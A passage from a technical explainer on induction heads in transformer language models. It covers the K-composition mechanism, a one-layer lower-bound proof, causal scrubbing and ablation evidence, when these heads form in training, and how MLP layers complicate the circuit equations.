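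When the current token hasn't appeared before, the trained induction heads attend to the start token and write almost nothing. Attention weights alone would make the start token seem important in these cases, so Elhage and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector at that position when they displayed attention patterns.

### The term that shifts the keys

To see where the shifted keys come from in the equations, take a second-layer head h. The residual stream it reads at position i is the embedding plus the output of every first-layer head g:

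x_i = W_E t_i + Σ_g Σ_k A^g_ik W_OV^g W_E t_k

The attention score from i to j is x_iᵀ W_QK^h x_j. With twelve first-layer heads, each side of this product has thirteen parts, so multiplying out gives 169 terms. One compares the two tokens directly, as a one-layer model does. Twelve involve only Q-composition, twelve only K-composition, and 144 involve both. The K-composition term for the previous-token head p is

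t_iᵀ W Σ_k A^p_jk t_k, where W = W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^p W_E

Elhage and colleagues write the term as Id ⊗ A^(h−1) ⊗ W, where h−1 labels the previous-token head. Id leaves the query's token where it is. A^(h−1) moves each token's identity one position forward on the key side. W, which compares the query with the key, is a table with a row for every possible current token and a column for every possible token before the attended position. If the previous-token head puts all its attention on the preceding position, the term reduces to t_iᵀ W t_(j−1), a single entry of this table.

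That entry has to be large when the row and the column belong to the same token, so W must have large values on its diagonal. For example, for the head to attend from "urs" to the token that followed an earlier "urs", the largest entry in the row for "urs" must be in the column for "urs". W is the QK counterpart of the copying matrices in the previous section. In the worked example, it is 6 times the identity matrix.

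A trained head can only approximate this, because W has rank at most 64, the head's dimension, which is far lower than the number of tokens. Approximate matching may still work well because, as *The Transformer Cookbook* notes, the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Tokens with similar vectors would then partly match, which fits the observation that induction heads also continue sequences that repeat only approximately.

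Models that store positions in the residual stream can also find the match by token position, but the 2021 models can't because their residual stream holds no position vectors.

### Checks on the trained model

Elhage and colleagues first looked for heads that could be working together. For K-composition between a first-layer head g and a second-layer head h, their score was

‖W_QK^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖)

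The vertical bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The Q-composition score replaces W_QK^h with its transpose, and the V-composition score replaces it with W_OV^h. The group subtracted from each score the value expected for random matrices of the same shapes. In the diagram they first published, only one first-layer head stood out, and only through K-composition with several second-layer heads. It attended mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back.

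The group next tested the induction heads' behaviour on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times, so that statistics learned in training would not help. The heads still attended from a repeated token to the one that had followed it earlier. This shows that they had not only memorised common phrases, but not how they find the match.

Eigenvalues provided evidence about the mechanism. If the theory is right, the OV circuit must copy and the K-composition table W must match tokens with themselves, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. In a plot of every head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the two circuits, all the induction heads lay in the extreme corner where both were high. The group considered whether selecting these heads for strong K-composition had guaranteed this result. It had not, because a composition score measures only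 the size of a matrix product, and a large product could have had negative eigenvalues, which would have meant avoiding matches. The selection also did not involve the OV eigenvalues.

Each pair of heads had a low V-composition score, but the model has 144 such pairs, and their combined effect could still matter. To measure it, Elhage and colleagues recorded the attention patterns and ran the model repeatedly with those patterns frozen. In one run they saved every head's output but added none of them to the residual stream, so only the direct path from embedding to unembedding affected the logits. In the next run they added the saved outputs, which the heads had computed from the embeddings alone. This run therefore included the effect of each head acting alone, but not of heads reading each other's outputs. The difference in loss between this run and the normal model is the contribution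 of V-composition, and it was small. Among the heads acting alone, those in the second layer mattered more. Freezing the patterns preserves the effects of Q- and K-composition, so this experiment doesn't show how much either contributes.

These checks did not come with an exact definition of "induction head". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the term's earlier use as a name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together.

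### Why one layer is not enough

The embedding of B doesn't record which token came before it. A head in a one-layer model can score B using only the two tokens and their positions. It therefore gives B the same score from the final A in A B C A as in C B A A, although B follows an A only in the first. This is a good reason to expect one layer to fail, but it is not a proof, because the attention weight on B also depends on the other tokens, through the competition Shlegeris described, and the model has several heads.

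Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, supply a proof for models below a certain size. In their version of the task, the model must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one, or a special symbol if there was none. Let h be the number of heads, m the embedding dimension, p the number of bits in each number and n the length of the text. Any one-layer transformer that solves the task for all sequences of three symbols must satisfy

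hmp = Ω(n)

so the product of the three quantities must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

The proof turns the transformer into a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob has the position of one of them. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing the position, and he must then name the bit. Her message must be at least k bits long, because with a shorter one, some two different strings would produce the same message.

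Suppose Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second. They build a sequence together, with Alice's bits in every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark, giving 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. A transformer that solves the induction task must output the symbol that followed the first question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

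At the last position, each head computes a weighted average of value vectors. Alice can compute the average over her own tokens without knowing Bob's. For each head, she needs to send him only that average, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of her tokens' total exponentiated score, which is one number. Bob combines these with the same quantities for his tokens and completes the computation. For h heads, the message takes a constant times hmp bits. It must contain at least k bits, and the sequence has n = 2k + 1 tokens, so hmp must grow with n.

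This argument doesn't apply to a two-layer model, because the first layer can combine each of Alice's tokens with Bob's token before it. Alice then can't calculate her part of the second layer's sum alone. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and a precision that grows only with the logarithm of n.

The theorem allows any function to process the attention layer's output, so it also covers a one-layer full model, with an MLP layer after the heads. The MLP layer can correct a skip-trigram error, as the neuron in the previous section did, but it can't remove the limit on what the attention layer passes to it.

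The bound is less decisive for the actual 2021 models. A model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has a product of about 12,300, even if m counts only the dimensions inside each head. This is well above the context length of 2,048, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a model solving the task. The evidence that one-layer models don't use induction heads is empirical. Elhage and colleagues found none in their one-layer models, and *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) reports difficulty training one-layer models on the task but success with two layers.

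*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this kind don't show that a given number of heads must fail regardless of dimension and precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) removes the limit on precision, but for a different task, in which the model must apply a function twice.

### The correction to the composition diagram

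The 2021 diagram of composition scores was wrong. Elhage and colleagues had written a software library to handle large matrices of low rank efficiently. One of its shortcuts reordered the factors of a matrix product, which is valid for some quantities but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, if

P = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and Q = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

then PQ is the zero matrix, while QP equals P. Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but their norms are 0 and 1.

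The faulty score happened to be very good at detecting induction. It measured how much an induction head builds its query from the directions that the previous-token head writes to, and it filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head. It also shows more composition elsewhere, mainly between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

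Such a head could let an induction head compare more than one preceding token. If a text contains "red car stopped" and "blue car turned" and ends with "red car", matching only "car" gives two candidates, "stopped" and "turned". Matching "red" as well selects "stopped". Elhage and colleagues had already seen other two-layer models develop heads that attend slightly further back, so the correction fits their general account. But it weakens the description of this model as one previous-token head feeding several induction heads, with every other head acting independently.

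### Causal scrubbing of the two-head explanation

Composition scores show which connections the weights permit. Researchers at Redwood Research tested how much of an induction head's effect the standard explanation accounts for. Their method, causal scrubbing, starts from a hypothesis about which paths carry the information a component uses. They run the model with activations from the real text on those paths and activations from an unrelated text on all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should stay the same.

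The researchers studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads in each layer, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The model had layer normalisation, and position vectors entered only the queries and keys. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. They tested predictions only after tokens for which a simple induction rule generally improves on bigram statistics. On these predictions, the original loss was 0.160. Giving the two induction heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The researchers reported how much of this 0.053 difference each hypothesis recovered.

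The first hypothesis was the two-head explanation, in which the induction heads' queries and values come directly from the embeddings, and their keys come only from the previous-token head, which always reads the preceding token. The researchers tested these claims separately and then together. Each later hypothesis modified the previous one.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
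|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-head explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also pass on the current or previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads keep their real attention patterns | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead, three of the four count as reading only the current token in queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
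| A rule covers unusual cases of the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The two-head explanation recovers just over a third of the loss, although each of its parts recovers more. In every row, the combined figure is within two percentage points of the product of the other three (e.g. 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36), as we would expect if the errors in the queries, keys and values were roughly independent. Because the figures roughly multiply, the explanation of the whole head can be poor even when the explanations of its parts are moderately good.

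The largest improvement came from including the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend strongly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads appear to have learned to read these copies as well as the embedding. Three first-layer heads also often attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. From "Democratic", one attended to every earlier "Democratic" in the text. Since first-layer heads read only embeddings, this produces nearly the same output as attending to the current token alone, so the fifth hypothesis could describe these heads simply and still recover 86 per cent.

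The previous-token head also did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the apostrophe takes up two tokens, it attended from "ve" back to "I". It behaved unusually after "a" and "an", and at full stops. The last hypothesis uses a short list of such cases to separate typical positions from atypical ones. It recovers slightly less than the fourth hypothesis's 91 per cent, but it is much more specific about what the heads do.

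*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), also from Redwood Research, applied a related method to a model with the same architecture and head numbers, apparently the same one. It tested every one of the first 300 tokens in each of 100,000 texts. The two-head explanation accounted for 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect. Adding what the other first-layer heads read from single positions raised this to 48.6 per cent, and using a three-token window raised it to 55.2 per cent.

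These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from causal scrubbing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss on each token, so improvements on some tokens could not offset deteriorations on others. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, where the two can cancel. The two tests also used different selections of tokens. In both, however, the two-head explanation failed as a full account, and the same changes improved it.

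In the path-patching experiments, the researchers found a second behaviour in one of the induction heads. The simplified model did worse than the original at predicting names, such as "Batiste", that had already appeared, even where no earlier sequence was repeating. They proposed that the head also "parrots": it attends to earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever the current token is, and raises their logits. Allowing for this brought the explained share of the head's effect, by this measure, to 73.5 per cent. Parroting resembles what copying heads do in one-layer models, so the head seems to combine induction with a cruder kind of copying.

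### When the simple circuit does appear

In some settings, a trained model contains almost exactly the two-head circuit. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained an attention-only model with two layers and one head in each. Each input was an artificial list of items and labels, followed by an item whose label the model had to supply. In the trained weights, the first layer's attention table had large values only on the line just below its diagonal, so each position attended to the one before it. A diagonal in the second layer's weights matched the current item with what the first head had retrieved, and a diagonal in the output weights copied the label.

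They then studied a simplified version of the model and proved that, under idealised conditions, 19 numbers describe everything training can change in it. In practice, only three of them grew large, one for each step of the circuit, and training those three alone led to nearly the same result. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports a similarly clean division between the layers on another artificial task. As the loss fell, previous-token heads appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second at the same time.

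Giving a model more heads than it needs can complicate the induction circuit, even without natural language. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer attention-only model with eight second-layer heads on an artificial labelling task, which it solved with 99.99 per cent accuracy. All eight heads showed some induction. Accuracy was still about 98 per cent with only the strongest head, and also with only the other seven. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads without the other two. The model could also learn the task with a single second-layer head, but more slowly.

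Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, although several of them could each do much of the task alone. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that a head may perform induction even if removing it alone changes little.

The induction circuit is still usually summarized as a pair of heads. Barez and colleagues describe the pair as sufficient for induction in a two-layer model, and say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLP layers. Two such heads can do the task, but trained attention-only models already use more than that. So if the induction heads in a model with MLP layers read from several earlier heads, or match more than one token, that alone is not evidence that the MLP layers have changed the circuit.

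## Induction heads in models trained with MLP layers

The 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues is still the most direct comparison of induction heads with and without MLP layers. They trained two series of small models with one to six layers, one series with MLP layers and one without. Every model had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and was trained on the same 10 billion or so tokens in the same order. At equal depth, the models with MLP layers are larger because those layers add parameters. The researchers trained both series again on a second dataset made up only of internet books. They also analysed six full models that Anthropic used for several projects, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. In total, they studied 34 models, including a few with a modified architecture, and performed more than 50,000 ablations of single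 heads.

### A definition based on behaviour

In 2021 the evidence for the mechanism came from weights, mainly the eigenvalues of a head's OV circuit and of the table that matches its keys with its queries. These calculations are much harder in a model with MLP layers, because part of what a head reads comes from neurons. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token or of the last few tokens (prefix matching). Its output must also raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

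Every head received a score for prefix matching and a score for copying. The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that the head gives to the tokens induction would select while the model reads the same 25 random tokens four times in a row. For the copying score, the head's output is multiplied by the unembedding, and the score is the share of the total increase in logits that goes to the attended token.

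The same test works on any transformer, but it doesn't show how a head finds the match. In GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the residual stream, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism that uses Q-composition and the positions of earlier tokens. A head that works this way also passes the test. They compared their scores with measures computed from the weights, and the two agreed well, but they could make this comparison only in small attention-only models.

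The copying score also measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it misses any contribution that a later MLP layer turns into a prediction. One head in the 40-layer model, which took part in translation, scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying. Models with more than 16 layers also contained a few heads that matched prefixes but lowered the logit of the attended token. These heads do not meet the definition of an induction head, and the researchers could not explain them.

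### One early window in training

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss at the 50th token of a text and its loss at the 500th. This score was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose abruptly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the probability a model gives to the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th (as a geometric average). Prefix-matching scores rose in the same period, and the loss curve had a bump.

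Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer, with or without MLP layers. None formed in one-layer models, and the score stayed low. The reported window for their formation is roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, although a range of 1 to 3 billion is also reported for the small models.

The models' predictions changed as induction would lead one to expect. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" first appears. During the window, models became better at predicting later parts of "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting that first "Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" again.

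The changes might instead have come from the training schedule. The small models' weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, changed only at about 5 billion tokens, after their heads had formed. But their learning rate was still rising during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the window. The same pattern appeared on the books dataset, so it does not depend on one collection of text.

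The evidence on timing is weaker for the largest models. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each small model but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model, with each snapshot taken after about twice as much training as the one before. Roughly one snapshot therefore falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, so two changes could look simultaneous even if they happened far apart in training.

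### Why the same score need not mean the same mechanism

After the window, the in-context learning score was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, and it changed little during the rest of training. The score is a difference between two losses, both of which are lower in a larger model, so a similar score does not necessarily mean that induction heads contribute equally in all these models.

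Suppose a small model's loss falls from 4.0 nats at the 50th token to 3.6 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. Both models would score 0.4. But the large model already predicts many of the easy tokens by the 50th position, so its remaining improvement probably comes from harder ones and may require other mechanisms.

Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. Using other pairs of positions for the score made little difference. They could not explain why the greater ability of large models so closely balances the greater difficulty of the remaining predictions. In the terms of the first section, the equal scores show that a behaviour transfers, but not whether induction heads contribute to it equally.

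### Smeared keys

To go beyond observing that two things happen together, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction would need only one attention layer. Each head learns a number s between 0 and 1 and mixes the key at each position with the key before it:

new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" uses the term "smeared keys" for keys that mix each token's own key with the key of the token before it. This mixing gives a token's key the information about the preceding token that a previous-token head would otherwise supply. In the text A B C A, a head that gives each token's own key a weight of s = 0.1 gives B a key that is 0.1 of its own and 0.9 of A's. If a query from A scores 6 against A's key and 0 against all others, the score for attending from the final A to B is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, the same as in the two-layer example in the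 previous section. The values are not smeared, so the head still copies B.

With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present this result and the training window as the standard account.

A one-layer model has no earlier heads to build on, so composition between heads cannot explain its improvement with smeared keys. However, smeared keys also help any other head that needs to know which token came before the one it attends to, so the experiment doesn't isolate induction completely. The modified models also had at most two layers. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but added that larger models might use further mechanisms or change mechanisms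 during training.

### What ablation shows with and without MLP layers

The ablations test more directly whether models rely on induction heads. In each small model, Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero, while keeping the attention patterns fixed at their values from a normal run. Removing a previous-token head this way doesn't disrupt the induction heads that depend on it, because their attention patterns stay the same.

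With attention patterns frozen, an attention-only model's output is the sum of contributions from its heads and the direct path. The direct path can't learn from the context, so all in-context learning must come from the heads, and removing them one at a time is a principled way to measure how much each contributes. Nearly all of the in-context learning in these models appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training.

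Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because some tokens can be predicted from either stored statistics or the context. If an ablation damages the model's ability to predict from stored statistics, the context can improve its predictions more.

With MLP layers, the heads' contributions to the output are no longer additive, even when the attention patterns are frozen. Removing a head can therefore make it look more or less important than it is. A head may supply a constant amount that keeps a neuron in its useful range, so removing the head could disable the neuron even if the head carries no information about the context. If a neuron can use the output of either of two heads, removing one may do little harm even though the neuron needs at least one of them.

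The small models with MLP layers gave broadly similar results, with some exceptions. In the four-layer model, the effects of single ablations were much less peaked than in any other model. In the six-layer model, removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Such anomalies can also occur without MLP layers. In the six-layer attention-only model, removing one head that was not an induction head had an effect like reversing the changes made during the window.

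Olsson and colleagues did not ablate the full-scale models. Each ablation required running 10,000 texts, and larger models have more heads and need more compute per run. They graded the evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning separately from the evidence that these heads contribute most of it.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
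|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their grades for each line of evidence show what the second row rests on.

| Evidence that induction heads contribute most | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
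|---|---|---|---|
| Timing in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Known mechanism | Weak | None | None |
| Examples of flexible copying | None | None | Plausibility |
| Similarity to small models | None | None | Analogy |

Ablation evidence accounts for most of the difference between the columns. The researchers were comfortable concluding that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning in small attention-only models, but called the same evidence "only suggestive for the MLP case". The medium grade for large models is based mainly on evidence about timing.

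"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) could not reverse-engineer induction heads in any model with MLP layers, but it rated the mechanistic evidence that these heads contribute *some* in-context learning as strong for small models with or without MLP layers. For models with MLP layers, the argument relies on observed behaviour. If a head copies repeated sequences, it must help the model predict text that repeats. This is reasonable, but it does not establish that the head finds the earlier sequence through the two-head circuit found in attention-only models.

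### The position of induction heads

The position of induction heads changed in models that had MLP layers and were deeper. In the small attention-only models, induction heads formed in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLP layers, more of them formed in the second-to-last layer. In the 24- and 40-layer models, most formed before the halfway point. An induction head in the middle of a model can pass what it copies to many later layers, whereas one in the last layer can influence little except the logits.

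Later work also found induction heads well before the last layer, though not at a fixed depth. In a comment published with the 2022 study, Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another family of open models, and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, found all five of their model's induction heads in layer 12 of 24. That model compresses its keys and values through a shared bottleneck, and they suggest this forces the heads into one layer. The heads' induction scores on simple stories were only 0.19 to 0.25, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

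### Other heads that could form at the same time

Olsson and colleagues considered another explanation for the window. Larger models have more heads, so they have more room for mechanisms that use Q- or K-composition for purposes other than induction. If all these composing heads form in the same window, then above some model size the other composing heads could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do. The model may be gaining a general ability to pass information between layers during the window, with induction as one of its first uses.

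More than 75 per cent of the final in-context learning score appeared during the window. Other heads formed alongside the induction heads, so timing alone can't show how much of this share came from induction heads. The case for induction heads is also stronger at the end of the window than at the end of training, since the mechanisms may change while the score stays constant.

Olsson and colleagues, however, doubted that a switch to a different mechanism could occur without leaving a trace, since small and large models looked alike on all their measures of training. How strong this argument is depends on whether those measures would detect such a switch. Prefix-matching scores would show that induction heads were still present, and the in-context learning score would show that the total gain was similar, but neither would show which heads produced the gain.

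### What determines when induction heads form

The 2022 study had one training run per model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, 2025) trained many models of the GPT-2 architecture, which includes MLP layers, and saved 30 checkpoints of each over the course of 1 billion training tokens. They varied the batch size B (the number of texts a model processes before each weight update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each text). They also included published Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters.

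They dated the emergence of induction heads from the point where the best prefix-matching score begins to climb steeply. The number of training tokens at that point closely followed

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.986. Model size was not a significant predictor. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, and about 820 million for batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after more tokens but fewer updates. The researchers repeated six of the configurations with three random seeds, and the timing varied little.

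This helps explain why the models studied in 2022 formed induction heads in the same window, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, despite their different sizes. They all had the same context size and, early in training, processed about a million tokens per update. The window therefore depends partly on how Anthropic trained these models, and may not apply to others.

However, the formula doesn't reproduce the 2022 timings. With the small models' settings, it gives about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. Those models had a context of 8,192 tokens, longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues tested, and their learning rate was still rising at that point. Either difference could explain the gap.

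Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Models trained on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed none. In another experiment, the researchers generated text in which they controlled how often a token A recurred after an earlier A B, and how often B then followed. When B followed in only 10 per cent of cases, induction heads never formed, however often A recurred. Making B follow more reliably had a larger effect than making A recur more often.

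With repeated runs and more frequent checkpoints, these results fill two gaps from 2022, at least for timing. The measurements cover only induction, so they don't test the suggestion that other composing heads form in the same window.

### Evidence for the same wiring

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, studied the connection between previous-token heads and induction heads in full models by following Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters through 22 checkpoints each. Neither kind of head was visible up to about 0.5 billion tokens. Between roughly 1 and 4 billion tokens, the main previous-token head formed. Its average attention to the preceding token rose from 0.37 to 0.95 between updates 512 and 1,000 in both models. Induction behaviour followed within the same window, along with better predictions on repeated text and stronger K-composition between the heads.

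In the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, Li ranked every earlier head by the strength of its K-composition with each of three induction heads. The same previous-token head came first each time, out of 128, 160 and 176 candidates. Li found the same in GPT-2 small. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of weight-based evidence for models with MLP layers. However, the ranking covers only the direct connection between two heads and doesn't account for what the MLP layers in between do with the first head's output.

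Li also tested the connection with an intervention. Pythia and Llama models represent position by rotating queries and keys, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Li removed the part of this dependence that distinguishes a step backwards from a step forwards, one head at a time, and measured the loss on repeated random sequences. In each of three models, the loss rose most when Li changed one of the two heads that attended most strongly to the previous token.

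| Model | Loss before | Loss after changing that head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

Between 92 and 99 per cent of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. The results support the claim that full models still use a previous-token head for induction, even with 8 billion parameters. Li did not trace the head's output along separate paths, so some of its effect may reach the induction heads through other heads or MLP layers.

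### Ablating larger models

Some of the missing ablations of larger models have now been done. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) identified induction heads by their attention patterns in several full models. The largest was OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu removed the heads as a group and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. In every model tested for induction, a set of three to six heads was necessary for the task. In Pythia 410M, removing all the heads that passed the identification threshold reduced accuracy on the induction task to zero.

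Xu used random tokens for this task, and the 1-billion-parameter models predicted the right token in only 1 to 5 per cent of cases before any ablation. That is far above chance with nearly 10,000 possible tokens, but it's still a weak ability to study. The test measures induction itself, whereas the 2022 ablations measured how much a model gains from context overall. It therefore provides the missing evidence for the claim that larger models need these heads to perform induction, but it doesn't show how much of their in-context learning depends on the heads.

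*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a further study by the same researcher, suggests that the timing of these ablations matters. Xu compared checkpoints of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, and counted a head as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as an even spread would, which is about 20 per cent of the total. At least three such heads were present by about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE. The heads in OLMo and OLMoE may have formed earlier, because the selected checkpoints were far apart and the first for OLMoE was already at 20 billion tokens.

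The induction heads that formed early in training were often different from those present at the end. Only about a third of the heads in the combined early and final sets were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads almost completely lost the induction pattern, while in Pythia a head that had shown no induction early on became one of the strongest. Barez and colleagues note that ablating a finished model shows only what it depends on at that point in training. Removing three early heads from Pythia lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but had no harmful effect at the end of training, when these heads mostly attended to the first token of the text.

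Some heads in OLMoE stopped showing the induction pattern but remained useful for induction. One came to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token instead of the tokens after them. Removing it still reduced the model's accuracy, which was 4.8 per cent, by 3.1 percentage points. Removing another head that had always attended this way had a similar effect. The two-head circuit includes no such head. Xu didn't study attention-only models, so it is unclear whether MLP layers affect the role of these heads or the replacement of early induction heads by later ones.

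## Why the equations stop at an MLP layer between two heads

In a two-layer attention-only model, the score that determines where an induction head attends is a sum of terms, each of which follows from the weights and the first-layer attention patterns. To rank head pairs in Pythia, Li measured one of these terms, the direct connection from a previous-token head to an induction head. In a full model, an MLP layer between the two heads adds terms that don't separate in the same way.

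### One attention score with an MLP layer in between

Take a two-layer full model with one head in its first layer, and leave layer normalisation aside. Write e_j for the embedding of the token at position j, h_j for the vector the head adds there, and m for the first MLP layer. The second-layer head then reads

x_j = e_j + h_j + m(e_j + h_j)

Its score for attending from position i to position j is x_iᵀ W_QK x_j. Each side has three parts, so the product has nine terms. With only the embedding on the query side, three of them remain:

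e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK h_j + e_iᵀ W_QK m(e_j + h_j)

The first term compares the two tokens directly, and the second is the K-composition term that induction depends on. Both have the same form as in the attention-only model because the first-layer head still takes only embeddings as input, so its attention pattern doesn't depend on the MLP layer. With twelve first-layer heads, all 169 terms of the attention-only expansion remain, and 27 new ones contain m.

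The third term can't be split into a part due to the token and a part due to the head, because m is nonlinear. Its separate responses to e_j and h_j leave a remainder:

m(e_j + h_j) − m(e_j) − m(h_j) + m(0)

This remainder depends on the token and the head's output together, and it belongs to neither.

This invented example adds one ReLU neuron to the two-layer circuit for the text A B C A. In the original circuit, the previous-token head wrote 0.9 of A at the position of B, which gave B a score of 5.4 from the final A. The neuron receives 1 from the embedding of B, 0.9 from the A that the head wrote, and a bias of −1. Each unit of its output lowers B's score by 5.

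| Tokens at the attended position | Direct term | Through the neuron | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, preceded by A | 5.4 | −4.5 | 0.9 |
| D, preceded by A | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| B, preceded by C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct term is 5.4 whenever A appears earlier, but in the first row the neuron's −4.5 cancels most of it. How much of that −4.5 is due to the head depends on whether the head's output or the token is added first. The neuron's input is 0 with the token alone and −0.1 with the head's output alone, and the neuron is inactive in both cases, so whichever is added second accounts for the whole change.

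A third answer comes from freezing the neuron in the state it has on this text, as Elhage and colleagues did with attention patterns. The neuron is active, so it passes its input on unchanged, and the −4.5 splits into −5 from the token, −4.5 from the head and +5 from the bias. This split is exact, but it holds only while the neuron stays active, and removing the head's output would switch the neuron off. All three answers are arithmetically correct, and the choice between them is a convention.

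The direct path between the two heads therefore still exists, and its strength can still be calculated from the weights, but its share of the score no longer can. Running the model on a text gives the value of every term for that text, but the values can differ for another text.

The MLP layer could even remove what the first head wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron reads a direction in the residual stream and writes its negative.

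### What the weights still show

Path expansion can start again on the far side of the nonlinearity. Write a_j for the list of neuron outputs at position j, so that the MLP layer adds W_out a_j to the stream. The third term becomes

e_iᵀ W_QK W_out a_j

The table W_Eᵀ W_QK W_out has a row for every token and a column for every neuron. Each entry is how much one unit of that neuron's output changes the score from that token. The inputs to the neurons also expand into separate contributions from tokens and heads, as in the one-layer full model, so only the step from a neuron's input to its output can't be expanded.

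Elhage and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to study MLP layers the way others had studied vision models, by finding out what each neuron represents, what activates it and where its output goes. They expected this to become harder in deeper models, where one MLP layer affects the next.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" bases its estimate of how much of a model one can understand without the MLP layers on a count of parameters. If the residual stream has d dimensions, a layer's four attention matrices have about 4d² parameters in total, and its two MLP matrices, with the usual fourfold width, have 8d². At 768 dimensions this is 2.4 million against 4.7 million, so attention accounts for a third. The paper puts the understandable share at "even smaller than 1/3rd", but it does not count which heads depend on MLP layers, so the share could be slightly or much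 smaller than a third.

### Matching longer prefixes with attention alone

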